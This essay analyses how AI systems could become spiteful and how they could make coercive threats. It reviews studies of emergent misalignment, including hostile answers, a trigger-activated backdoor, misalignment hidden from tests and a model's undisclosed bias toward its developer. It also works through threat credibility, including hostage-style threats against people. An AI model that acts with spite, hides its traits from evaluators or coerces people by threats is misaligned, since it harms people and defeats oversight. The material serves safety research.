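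Clifton thinks both cases are unlikely on their face and treats them as the extremes of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences. He doesn't argue this at length, but it is plausible for pure spite, which would require an agent to value nothing except another's failure. Even a very spiteful AI would probably want something else too, and could then settle with a selfish opponent. But when two spiteful agents face each other in the bargaining example, even s = 1 on both sides, which is far from the extreme, is enough for conflict to stop making them worse off.

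### Spite in people

Macé and colleagues think an unconditional wish to do great harm to others is rare in humans. But vengefulness is ubiquitous, and spite towards outsiders is common enough to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes. They also cite a 2019 review of research on revenge by Jackson and colleagues, which casts doubt on the idea that people take revenge as a deterrent. People take revenge in economic games even when they know they won't meet the other player again. When they choose a punishment, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another.

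Watson and colleagues measured how many people will pay to harm a stranger who has done nothing to them. Their 346 participants first earned points worth real money. Each could then pay up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times as much. The partner was really a computer program. Only 8.38% paid to lower the partner's score, while 66.47% paid to raise it and the rest did nothing. On the formula above, someone who pays one point to destroy three must have s greater than one-third. The 8.38% may be too high, because only 9 of the 16 spiteful participants who answered a follow-up question correctly reported what they had done. The other seven may have been confused or ashamed.

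Some earlier experiments found much more spite, with rates of up to 40%. Watson and colleagues suspect that those experiments' designs exaggerated it. Many let participants choose only between harming somebody and doing nothing, and in some, participants gave up nothing to cause the harm.

It is also hard to tell spite from a sense of fairness. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Researchers usually interpret the refusal of a low offer as punishment for unfairness. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, looked at how the people who refused behaved in a second game, where they divided the money themselves and the other player had no say. Some divided it fairly. Brañas-Garza and colleagues classify those who didn't as spiteful, although both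 groups had refused offers in the Ultimatum Game.

Spite tends to go with other unpleasant traits. Among 1,261 people studied by Moshagen and colleagues in 2018, spitefulness had a correlation of 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. A correlation of 1 would mean that the traits rise and fall in perfect step. Sadism may still be distinct from the other traits. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on a dark trait, only the sadists would spend extra time and effort to do so. These traits may go together in people because of human genes and upbringing, so the correlations are weak evidence about whether they would go together in an AI.

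### How spite can evolve

Spite is a puzzle for evolutionary biologists, who define it by its effects on reproduction. In their sense, a spiteful act lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both the victim and the one who commits it. William Hamilton's rule for the evolution of social behaviour is that a trait spreads if

−C + R × B > 0

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is their genetic relatedness. With spite, C is positive and B is negative, so the sum can be positive only if R is negative. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain that relatedness is negative when the actor has less in common with its victim than with the bystanders who benefit from the victim's misfortune. If R is −0.5, for instance, an act that costs the actor 3 and the victim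 10 comes to −3 + 5 = 2, so the trait spreads.

Patel and colleagues conclude that spite can't evolve unless animals direct it at those less related to them. Some biologists had thought that animals hold needlessly large territories to keep others out, as a form of indiscriminate spite. In Patel and colleagues' model, this behaviour is selfish because the owner's offspring face less competition. However, in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024), individuals evolve to damage the environment for whoever comes later, without distinguishing between victims, even though this lowers their own fitness. The biological definition doesn't settle what an animal wants. An animal can still act from a desire to harm when the harm helps it leave more offspring, so the rarity of spite in the biologists' sense gives little reason to think that such desires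 are rare.

Spite can also spread regardless of genetic relatedness if spiteful individuals mostly meet others who aren't spiteful. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) considers a game in which a player can give up c to inflict a harm b. Let r measure how much more often than chance players meet the opposite type. A spiteful player loses c but meets fewer spiteful partners, which spares it r × b of harm on average. Spite does better when r > c/b, so if a player gives up 1 to destroy 3, r has to be greater than one-third.

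Fulker, Forber, Smead and their co-authors then simulated populations of 50 agents that learned whom to visit and sometimes imitated one another. Everyone learned to avoid the spiteful agents and visit the harmless ones. The spiteful agents therefore spent much of their time with harmless partners, while the harmless agents received a stream of spiteful visitors. When the harm was large enough relative to what the spiteful agent lost by inflicting it, spite took over the whole population, even in cases where the overall value of r was too low for the standard rule to predict this. But spite died out if agents copied whoever had the highest total payoff rather than the highest payoff per meeting.

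Spite can also evolve because it changes how other agents behave. Economists study this with models in which agents pursue whatever preferences they have and selection acts on the material results. Take two firms whose profit is their own output multiplied by a price, where the price is 12 minus the output of both firms together. Two selfish firms each produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose one firm's owner wants to maximise its own profit minus a third of its rival's. That firm produces more, the selfish rival expects this and produces less, and the spiteful firm earns 17.28 while the rival earns 12.96. If both owners are spiteful in this way, each firm earns only 13.5, but neither benefits from changing, because a selfish firm facing a spiteful rival would earn 12.96.

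The strength of one-third comes from a formula by the economist Alex Possajennikov. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton restate and test it in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. The result requires each side to know the other's preferences. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* shows that with incomplete information only selfish preferences are stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that spite is no longer the only stable strategy if a firm can commit to a high output without it. In their simulations, spite regains its advantage when agents play many different games and the penalty for keeping a separate rule for each is high enough, because a single general preference is penalized less than a long list of commitments.

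### Spite as protection

The same reasoning suggests that some spite could protect an agent from exploitation. In the division of 10, a selfish agent will take 2 if it has to, and an opponent who knows this can offer it 2. An agent known to have s = 1 won't accept less than 5. Macé and colleagues accept that making AI systems less spiteful carries a risk, because an aligned AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals from misaligned rivals. They expect the effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may have committed to a demand before finding out. But spite could also weaken aligned AIs by making them less willing to form alliances against misaligned ones.

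An agent without spite could also hold out for 5 by adopting a policy of refusing anything less, and it would get the same protection if others believed it would stick to the policy. Once the opponent was defenceless, an agent that had refused low offers only to get a fair share would have no further reason to harm it, while an agent with s = 1 would still give up one unit of its own to destroy three of its opponent's.

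## How training could produce a spiteful AI, and how it might be prevented

Developers have no obvious reason to want a spiteful AI, so if one appears it will probably be a by-product of training. Macé and colleagues suggest four ways this could happen. Training could reward spite because it makes opponents give way, or it could reward harming rivals directly. An AI could also copy spite from people, or acquire it by generalising badly from what it learned. The case for the first two comes mostly from game theory, while many experiments on language models bear on imitation and generalisation.

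### Spite as a commitment device

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives each driver 3 points if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose one driver is spiteful and values an outcome at its own points minus s times the other driver's. If the other driver goes straight, swerving is worth 1 − 4s to the spiteful driver and a crash is worth 0, so it prefers the crash when s is above one-quarter. If the other driver swerves, the spiteful driver also does better by going straight, so it goes straight whatever the other does. A selfish opponent who knows this will swerve. The spiteful driver then scores 4 and the selfish one scores 1, so a training process that reinforces high scores will reinforce the spite.

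Macé and colleagues call this "spite as a commitment device". They expect it in games like Chicken, where the harder one side pushes, the less the other gains by pushing back. But two spiteful drivers crash and score nothing, so spite stops being an advantage once it is common. In self-play, where an AI trains against copies of itself, both sides would be spiteful and every game would end in a crash. As in the example of the two firms, the opponent also has to know about the spite. This route is therefore most plausible if an AI trains against a variety of opponents that can learn how spiteful it is.

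### Spite as a direct proxy for reward

Spite can also benefit an agent when nobody reacts to it, if training scores agents against one another. Suppose an act lowers an agent's score by 1 point and one rival's by 3. Selection on absolute score works against the act, because the agent ends up with fewer points. Selection on the agent's score relative to the average of the others may favour it. With N agents, the act lowers that average by 3/(N − 1), so the agent gains relative to the others only if 3/(N − 1) is greater than 1, meaning there are fewer than four agents.

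| Number of agents | Change in own score | Change in the others' average | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

More generally, in a group of N agents, giving up c points to take h points from one rival is advantageous when N is less than 1 + h/c. If giving up one point took 100 from a rival, doing so would be advantageous in any group of up to 100 agents.

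The same fraction, 1/(N − 1), appears in biological models of small populations, and Patel and colleagues classify the harm in those models as selfish. An AI that harms rivals only to raise its relative score is also competitive and not yet spiteful. It becomes spiteful if training leaves it wanting the harm for its own sake. Similarly, the program trained on CoinRun kept running to the right when the coin was somewhere else.

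A prize for first place can give an agent a reason to harm a rival even in a large field. Suppose, with invented scores, that an agent has 50 points, the leader has 51 and a hundred others have fewer than 40. If the agent gives up 1 point to take 3 from the leader, it wins by 49 to 48, even though its score falls relative to the average. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can occasionally take 100 points from an opponent, secretly and without losing any themselves. Players who want a high rank always have a reason to do this, unlike players who only want points. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments people have usually run, which offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself. He expects complex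 games to offer more.

Relative scoring turns any symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum one, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Duersch and colleagues show this by subtracting the opponent's payoff from each player's own. In Chicken, two drivers who crash then score zero, the same as two drivers who both swerve. Because the scoring no longer penalizes a crash, going straight is never worse than swerving.

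Developers already train language models on games that are zero-sum from the start. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on two-player zero-sum games to improve reasoning. In these games, any move that raises a model's reward lowers its opponent's, so the reward can't distinguish between the goals "raise my reward" and "lower my opponent's reward". This kind of ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation, and it would remain without self-play. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for winning games with hidden roles. One small model's win rate rose from 57% to 81% on the games it trained on and from 40% to 54% on others. The method worked best without self-play, when a single model learned while the models around it stayed fixed.

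Comparing scores is harmless if the things compared can't affect each other. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) scores each of a model's answers against a group average, a common way to make training more efficient. The answers can't affect each other, so this comparison gives the model no reason to harm anything. But the method also sets a "Challenger", which writes the prompts, against a "Solver" in a zero-sum game.

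There is some evidence that competitive training changes how a model behaves in other settings. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it then behaved more selfishly on unrelated tests, including the Dictator Game, where one player decides alone how to split a sum. This is evidence of selfishness, not of spite, which would mean giving up some of one's own payoff to leave others with less. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions unpublished experiments on whether reinforcement learning on games with a fixed total to divide makes models spiteful. The publications listed in the Center's *Summer Update 2026* don't include the results.

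### Spite learned from people

An AI that learns by imitating people could pick up their spite. Macé and colleagues give the example of a human demonstrator who often retaliates when there is nothing to gain. Training will favour an AI with the same disposition, because it will imitate that person accurately. Demonstrators could also teach rivalry by mistake, because human negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense.

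Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human text, and developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn to simulate many characters in the first stage, and that the later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model can already play spiteful characters before anyone trains it to be helpful. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told the model Gemma 2 27B that it was a sadist, and it wrote about the pleasure of breaking people. When they shifted the model's internal activity towards the Assistant, it declined to play along.

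The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a character a persona, meaning a collection of traits that tend to go together. This makes the correlations between human dark traits more relevant to AI. An AI might learn the pattern from stories and forum posts in which vengeful people are usually cruel and dishonest too, even though it doesn't share the genes and upbringing that may link these traits in people. If so, training that reinforced one trait could also strengthen the others.

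Text can make a model hostile without containing examples of a hostile AI. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on documents about people who use AI, varying only the motives those people were given. Models trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. They also scored higher on tests of dark traits. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, none of the 15 groups with one of these models and four ordinary agents lasted the full 12 months. The model's behaviour looks more like distrust and exploitation than spite, but a distrustful agent that sees wrongdoing everywhere has more occasions for revenge.

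### Spite as a failure of generalisation

Macé and colleagues also show how training could fail to remove excessive vengeance. Suppose agents learn to cooperate until somebody defects and then to punish the defector forever. If they all adopt this policy, nobody defects, so the punishment never happens during training and the agents never learn that it is too harsh. If they later met an opponent that defected by accident, they would punish it forever. The rule "harm defectors" may also be easier to learn than how much punishment is needed to deter them. Such excess has a human precedent, since several religions have taught that sinners suffer eternal torment.

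Betley, Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on one narrow bad behaviour could make it hostile in general. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and a follow-up paper in *Nature* in 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* overview summarises the original experiment and several that followed it.

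The broad misalignment didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. In another version, the model was trained to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, and it became hostile only when the trigger was present. Anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have missed the problem.

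Even harmless-looking training can have this result. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff fine-tuned the same model on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. On average, 15.9% of its answers to the questions from the original study were misaligned, and further tests suggested that this was because the tastes were unpopular.

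One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the character it is supposed to be. Somebody who secretly gives people insecure code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, whereas a teacher who provides it for a class isn't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and is shared by four unrelated subjects. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

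It is less clear that the character is a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about moral values. Models playing any of eight toxic characters gave low scores to care and fairness, but models fine-tuned on insecure code still gave both high scores. The paper concludes that the Assistant character had broken down, rather than simply been replaced by a toxic one. Questionnaires are weak evidence, since a malicious agent could claim to value kindness, but the result counts against the idea that these models have acquired one consistent evil personality. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question, and the competing explanations are a hidden persona, the intentions implied by the data, and properties of the training process itself.

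### What a hostile answer says about goals

These experiments suggest that spite could arise without anyone training for it. They show that models can produce malicious characters and that a small amount of unrelated training can bring one out. They are much weaker evidence that a model has a stable goal of harming people.

Part of the problem is how researchers measure hostility. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a test of whether a model is "evil". A second model reads each answer and rates from 0 to 100 how far the answer shows an intent to harm people or make them suffer out of malice and hatred. This is close to the definition of sadism, but the rating covers only the answer's text. A model that wrote a convincing speech for a villain would score highly even if it never acted on it.

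An agent with a terminal preference for harm should also show it in many situations, particularly when it has something to lose. The original emergent misalignment models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, earlier work had found that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that it doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, though this depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A terminal goal in a capable agent ought to be harder to switch on and off, because the agent would have a reason to protect it.

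A lack of hostile answers is also weak evidence that a model isn't spiteful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training data. Models can also act on preferences without stating them. In a 2026 study summarised by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in its developer, Anthropic, than when the company was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose this influence. A spiteful preference could affect a model's advice in the same way without the model ever writing anything cruel.

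### Testing for spite

A better test would let a model harm somebody at a loss to itself, when the harm couldn't deter anyone or help the model win. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes a task that comes close. The player watches somebody divide 30 points with a third person, and can then reduce the divider's points to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. If the divider keeps 27 and the player gives up 9 to destroy them, the player's s must be above one-third, provided that it gains nothing else from the punishment. Increasing the number of points the player must give up until it stops punishing would give a rough measure of s. Offering the same choice after fair divisions would help to distinguish vengefulness from a general wish to harm.

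Experiments so far have had mixed results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) looked for retaliation in a game where players can pay to punish one another. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave out in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12, which suggests the agents weren't taking revenge. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) measured models before and after they played social dilemma games. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher afterwards on all four antisocial traits tested, while gpt-oss-120b scored higher on four of six prosocial ones. In *neuralFOMO*, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept cooperating whatever their opponents did.

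Developers will sometimes want an AI to punish bad behaviour or risk a conflict, so Macé and colleagues argue that any such test must also establish why the AI does so, which is harder. They suggest using alignment tools to examine the reasoning behind each punishment. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed identifying the properties of AI systems that make catastrophic conflict more likely and then measuring them in current systems. The organisation has since shifted its emphasis from measuring such traits to understanding how they arise. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits of particular interest, including in cases where there is no conflict. The organisation reasons that it would be much better for a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people than malicious. By mid-2026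 it had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, with an updated agenda to follow.

### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is to select models on their absolute performance. In the example above, an agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 then always does worse. But absolute scoring isn't enough if the agents are competing for a fixed prize, because whatever one of them loses is available to another. It also still rewards spite that works as a commitment, since the spiteful driver in Chicken gets the higher absolute score. Macé and colleagues therefore also propose replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and removing games that resemble Chicken. They make an exception for alignment methods that depend on competition, such as debate, in which two AIs argue against each other so that a human judge can see the flaws in both arguments.

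If agents have to compete, developers could reward each one partly for its rival's success. With two agents and relative scoring, the harmful act lowers the rival's score by 3 points and raises the agent's reward by 2. If the agent also receives a fraction w of its rival's score, that gain shrinks by 3w, so the agent no longer benefits from the act once w reaches two-thirds.

Oesterheld proposes splitting tournament entrants into two groups at random. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so nobody can improve their rank by hurting an opponent. But each strategy then meets about half as many opponents, which makes the results a less reliable measure of how good it is. Outsiders could also restore the incentive to hurt opponents by ranking all the entrants together.

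### Changing what training teaches

Macé and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and telling human demonstrators how to behave towards other agents, so that models don't learn spite by imitation. The filtering might have to be very thorough, since *Social Priors* found changes in models' beliefs even when documents about antisocial users made up only 1% of the training text. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training data.

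A filter for cruelty would miss a dataset of unusual tastes in architecture, but persona vectors might catch it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can find it by comparing the model's activity when it displays the trait with its activity when it doesn't. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that the researchers who proposed the method in 2025 found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along such a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They suggested measuring training data against the vectors before using it, so that developers could set aside data likely to strengthen a bad trait. This requires a vector for the right trait, and one for crude malice might not detect a tendency to take revenge only when provoked.

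In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In a toy example summarised by the Center on Long-Term Risk, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without that instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, there was less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The same reasoning explains why insecure code for a security class did no wider damage. Inoculation prompting also reduced emergent misalignment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that Anthropic found it effective against the misalignment that comes from learning to cheat on tasks.

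To use this against spite, developers might tell a model to hurt its opponent at the start of each competitive training game, hoping that it wouldn't do so without being told. Later work has made the method look less reliable. Riché and Warncke found that some of its apparent success comes from models learning to show a trait only when the prompt looks like the ones in training. When they varied the wording of the instruction, wanted traits carried over better to normal use, but so did unwanted ones. Another 2026 study found that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait, which would be dangerous in a deployed model if that trait were spite.

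Researchers have since tried to close this gap. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added the instruction to only some of the training examples and gave varied ordinary prompts to the examples they were confident were safe. The unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. Another method, inoculation adapters, uses a removable component that already has the bad trait. Developers attach it during training, so that the rest of the model is under less pressure to learn the trait, and then discard it. This method seemed to work better than the alternatives across nine experimental set-ups, but how much better is uncertain.

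### Would the change survive?

Macé and colleagues expect these measures to matter most if alignment fails, so they have to explain how developers who can't give an AI the goals they intend could still keep one bad trait out of it. Their answer is that an agent's preferences are more persistent than its other features, because the agent will usually try to preserve them. If training can shape those preferences early enough, the effect might last indefinitely.

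In one of two possible accounts of how an AI gets its final goals, the order of events matters. The AI first picks up a loose set of motivations that help it earn reward, and these develop into a coherent goal. By then it understands the training process and behaves well mainly to keep training from changing that goal. Developers would have to remove spite before the goal formed, and they would need to predict both which motivations their training produces and what sort of goal those motivations become. Critics doubt that anyone could predict the resulting goal.

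In the other picture the order doesn't matter, and the result depends on what training rewards and which solutions are easiest for a neural network to learn. Making the reward less favourable to harm would then help, as long as the AI's goals end up resembling the reward. It wouldn't help if training tends to produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI with unrelated goals behaves well only until it can safely stop. Almost any goal could motivate this behaviour, so changing the reward would have little influence on which goal the AI had.

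Macé and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They say that current knowledge doesn't strongly rule out an effect, and that some of the measures are easy enough to be worth trying. They would give up if it turned out that neural networks don't learn motivations about other agents' preferences even after long training in groups, or that such motivations never survive into the final goal. Either finding would make their work pointless, largely because spite would then be less likely to arise.

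Experiments on current models can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how closely future systems will resemble them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have several quick ways to realign a misaligned model. That is encouraging for fixes made late in training, but it also suggests that later training could easily undo an early fix. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) accept that a perfectly rational AI's behaviour would follow from its goals, beliefs and way of making decisions, leaving nothing for a persona to explain. They also accept that strong optimisation might always produce certain traits, and that a superintelligent AI's character might be nothing like a human one. They describe their research as a bet that the first powerful systems will be similar enough to today's for some of the lessons to carry over. This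 seems less likely if reinforcement learning comes to dominate training, since they think the persona account fits that kind of training less well.

### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

If spite protects an agent in a bargain, removing it could help the agent's enemies. In Chicken, a driver who stops being spiteful may score 1 instead of 4. This risk is one reason Macé and colleagues think their proposals are only moderately more likely to do good than harm. But they doubt that rivals would react much to a change in an AI's spitefulness. They also point out that the objection applies only if the AI shares human values to some extent, because otherwise the AI that becomes easier to exploit is a misaligned one.

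The worry is greatest if rivals can observe an AI's preferences accurately, which is also when training is most likely to favour spite as a commitment device. If they can't, the AI loses little by giving up its spite. Spite could still arise from relative scoring or imitation in that case, but removing it would carry less risk.

An AI could also hold out for a fair deal without being spiteful, as in the division of 10. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning in games with several agents made language models so opportunistic that they could exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers then adapted a training method that takes account of how the other agents learn, to make models both cooperative and hard to exploit. If that works beyond the games they used, developers could train an AI to resist bad deals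 without relying on spite.

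## Threats, commitments and why they get carried out

An AI with no spite could still deliberately hurt people by carrying out a threat that had failed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how threats between people and between countries work, and little of his reasoning depends on the parties being human.

### What makes a threat credible

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies with a demand. Sometimes the threatener would want to do the harm anyway, as when a country says it will fight back against an invader, and only has to make its intentions known. Schelling's harder case is a threat the threatener would rather not carry out, because doing so would hurt both sides.

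Imagine an AI that demands 4 units of resources from a target. If the target refuses, the AI says, it will inflict harm that the target considers as bad as losing 10 units. Inflicting the harm would use up 1 unit of the AI's own resources. These numbers are invented, and the four possible outcomes are:

| What the target does | What the AI does | AI's gain | Target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Spares the target | 4 | −4 |
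| Pays | Inflicts the harm anyway | 3 | −14 |
| Refuses | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Inflicts the harm | −1 | −10 |

A target that believed the threat would give in, since losing 4 is better than losing 10. But once the target has refused, inflicting the harm would only make the AI worse off. A selfish AI would not carry out the threat, and a target that knew this would refuse.

A threat is credible if the target believes the threatener will carry it out. One way to make a threat credible is through a commitment, which binds the threatener's future action in a way others can take into account. Schelling's examples include staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on following through. Someone who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off may deter attackers better than someone who could still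 choose whether to set them off. The aim is to leave the other side with the last chance to avoid disaster.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. If inflicting the harm used up 20 of the AI's own units, a target that believed the commitment would still give in, because it would lose 4 by giving in and 10 by refusing.

An AI that deals with many targets may not need a formal commitment to carry out its threats, because it has a reputation to protect. If it uses 1 unit of resources to hurt one target as a demonstration to the others, and this persuades even one later target to hand over 4 units, the AI gains overall.

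### Why threats endanger what the target values

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling contrasts coercion with brute force. An army only has to be stronger than the defenders to seize a hill, but to make them hand it over, it needs to know what they treasure and fear. Schelling considers hostages the purest form of the power to hurt. He describes how Genghis Khan forced captives, including women, children and old men, to march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would hit them first. The tactic worked only on defenders who cared about the captives.

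In the example, the 10 units stand for whatever the target would hate to lose. An AI that only wants paperclips might give in to a threat to destroy paperclips, but not to a threat to torture people. A government, or an AI that protects people, will give up a lot to prevent people from suffering, which gives a threatener a reason to threaten those people. Surrogate goals are an attempt to break this link by giving threateners something harmless to threaten instead. The victims don't have to exist yet, since an AI with enough computers could threaten to create digital minds and make them suffer, as long as the target cared about such minds.

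The AI counts the 1 unit it spends on the harm, but not how bad the harm is for the victims. If it could do a thousand times as much harm for the same 1 unit, the expense would give it no reason to hold back. Schelling notes that, for deterrence, no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. A large enough threat works without being carried out, but only if the target always gives in.

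A threat that is hard to believe can sometimes still work if it is large enough. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which someone threatens a paperclip AI with the eradication of paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a small payment. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10 trillion units is an expected loss of 10, so a target that simply maximised expected utility would pay 4 to avoid it. Threateners therefore have a reason to make their threats astronomically large. Someone who makes a threat like this is probably bluffing, but an AI that could carry it out would have the same reason to make it so large.

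### The assurance that goes with a threat

A target also has to believe that complying will protect it. Schelling calls this an assurance in *The Art of Commitment* and argues that every coercive threat needs one. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if he thinks stopping will prevent the shot.

In the example, suppose the target thinks the AI will hurt it with probability p if it refuses and probability r if it pays. Paying is worthwhile only if 10(p − r) is greater than 4, which means the probability of harm must be more than 40 percentage points higher after a refusal than after a payment. A target that sees a 90% chance of harm if it refuses and a 60% chance if it pays will refuse, even though it finds the threat highly credible.

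Assurances are easier to give in deterrence, where the threatener wants to stop the target from starting something. The threatener can just wait, and each day without violence confirms that good behaviour is safe. Assurances are harder to give in what Schelling calls "compellence", which means making the target do something, such as hand over 4 units, because the target has to worry that the threatener will come back for more. A target that expected two demands of 4 would still comply, because 8 is less than 10, but one that expected three would refuse the first.

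Compellence often requires the threatener to start hurting the target and then offer to stop, because the target may not believe the threat until the harm begins. The bombing of North Vietnam is one of Schelling's examples. An AI that used this method would cause suffering even when its demands were met.

Even when the harm has already begun, a threat can fail if its targets have no assurance that complying will end it. In 2017, criminals linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, reports that only about 300 victims had paid a week later. Many doubted that paying would bring their files back, and the hackers did in fact make little effort to restore them. Some victims presumably had backups or couldn't work out how to pay,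 so distrust probably wasn't the only reason so few paid.

Even a sincere threatener can have trouble convincing the target that complying will prevent the punishment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes how South Africa's leaders refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected the sanctions against apartheid to continue even if they signed. Threateners can also lose control of allies who could punish the target themselves. If several hostile AIs could each hurt the same people, giving in to one wouldn't protect those people from the rest.

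### Why only conditional spite makes a good threat

Spite can take the place of a commitment. In the formula used earlier, an agent's utility is its own share minus s times the other party's share. Carrying out the threat after a refusal is then worth −1 + 10s to the AI. If s is above 0.1, this is positive, and the threat is credible without a contract or reputation. Schelling mentions that a threatener could pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage to itself, though he suspects this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

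If the AI's spite is unconditional, its threat is credible but its promise to spare a target that pays is not, because it values the harm just as much after being paid. It would take the 4 units and then hurt the target as well. A target that understands this expects to lose 14 by paying and 10 by refusing, so it refuses, and the AI hurts it.

A moderately spiteful AI would want to solve this problem by binding itself to spare anyone who pays. It values a payment without harm at 4 + 4s, because it gains 4 and enjoys the target's loss of 4. It values harm without a payment at 10s − 1. It therefore prefers the payment when s is below five-sixths. Above that, it would rather hurt the target than take the payment, so there is nothing to bargain about. Schelling makes the same point about human enemies. If each side's greatest pleasure were the other's pain, they would simply hurt each other.

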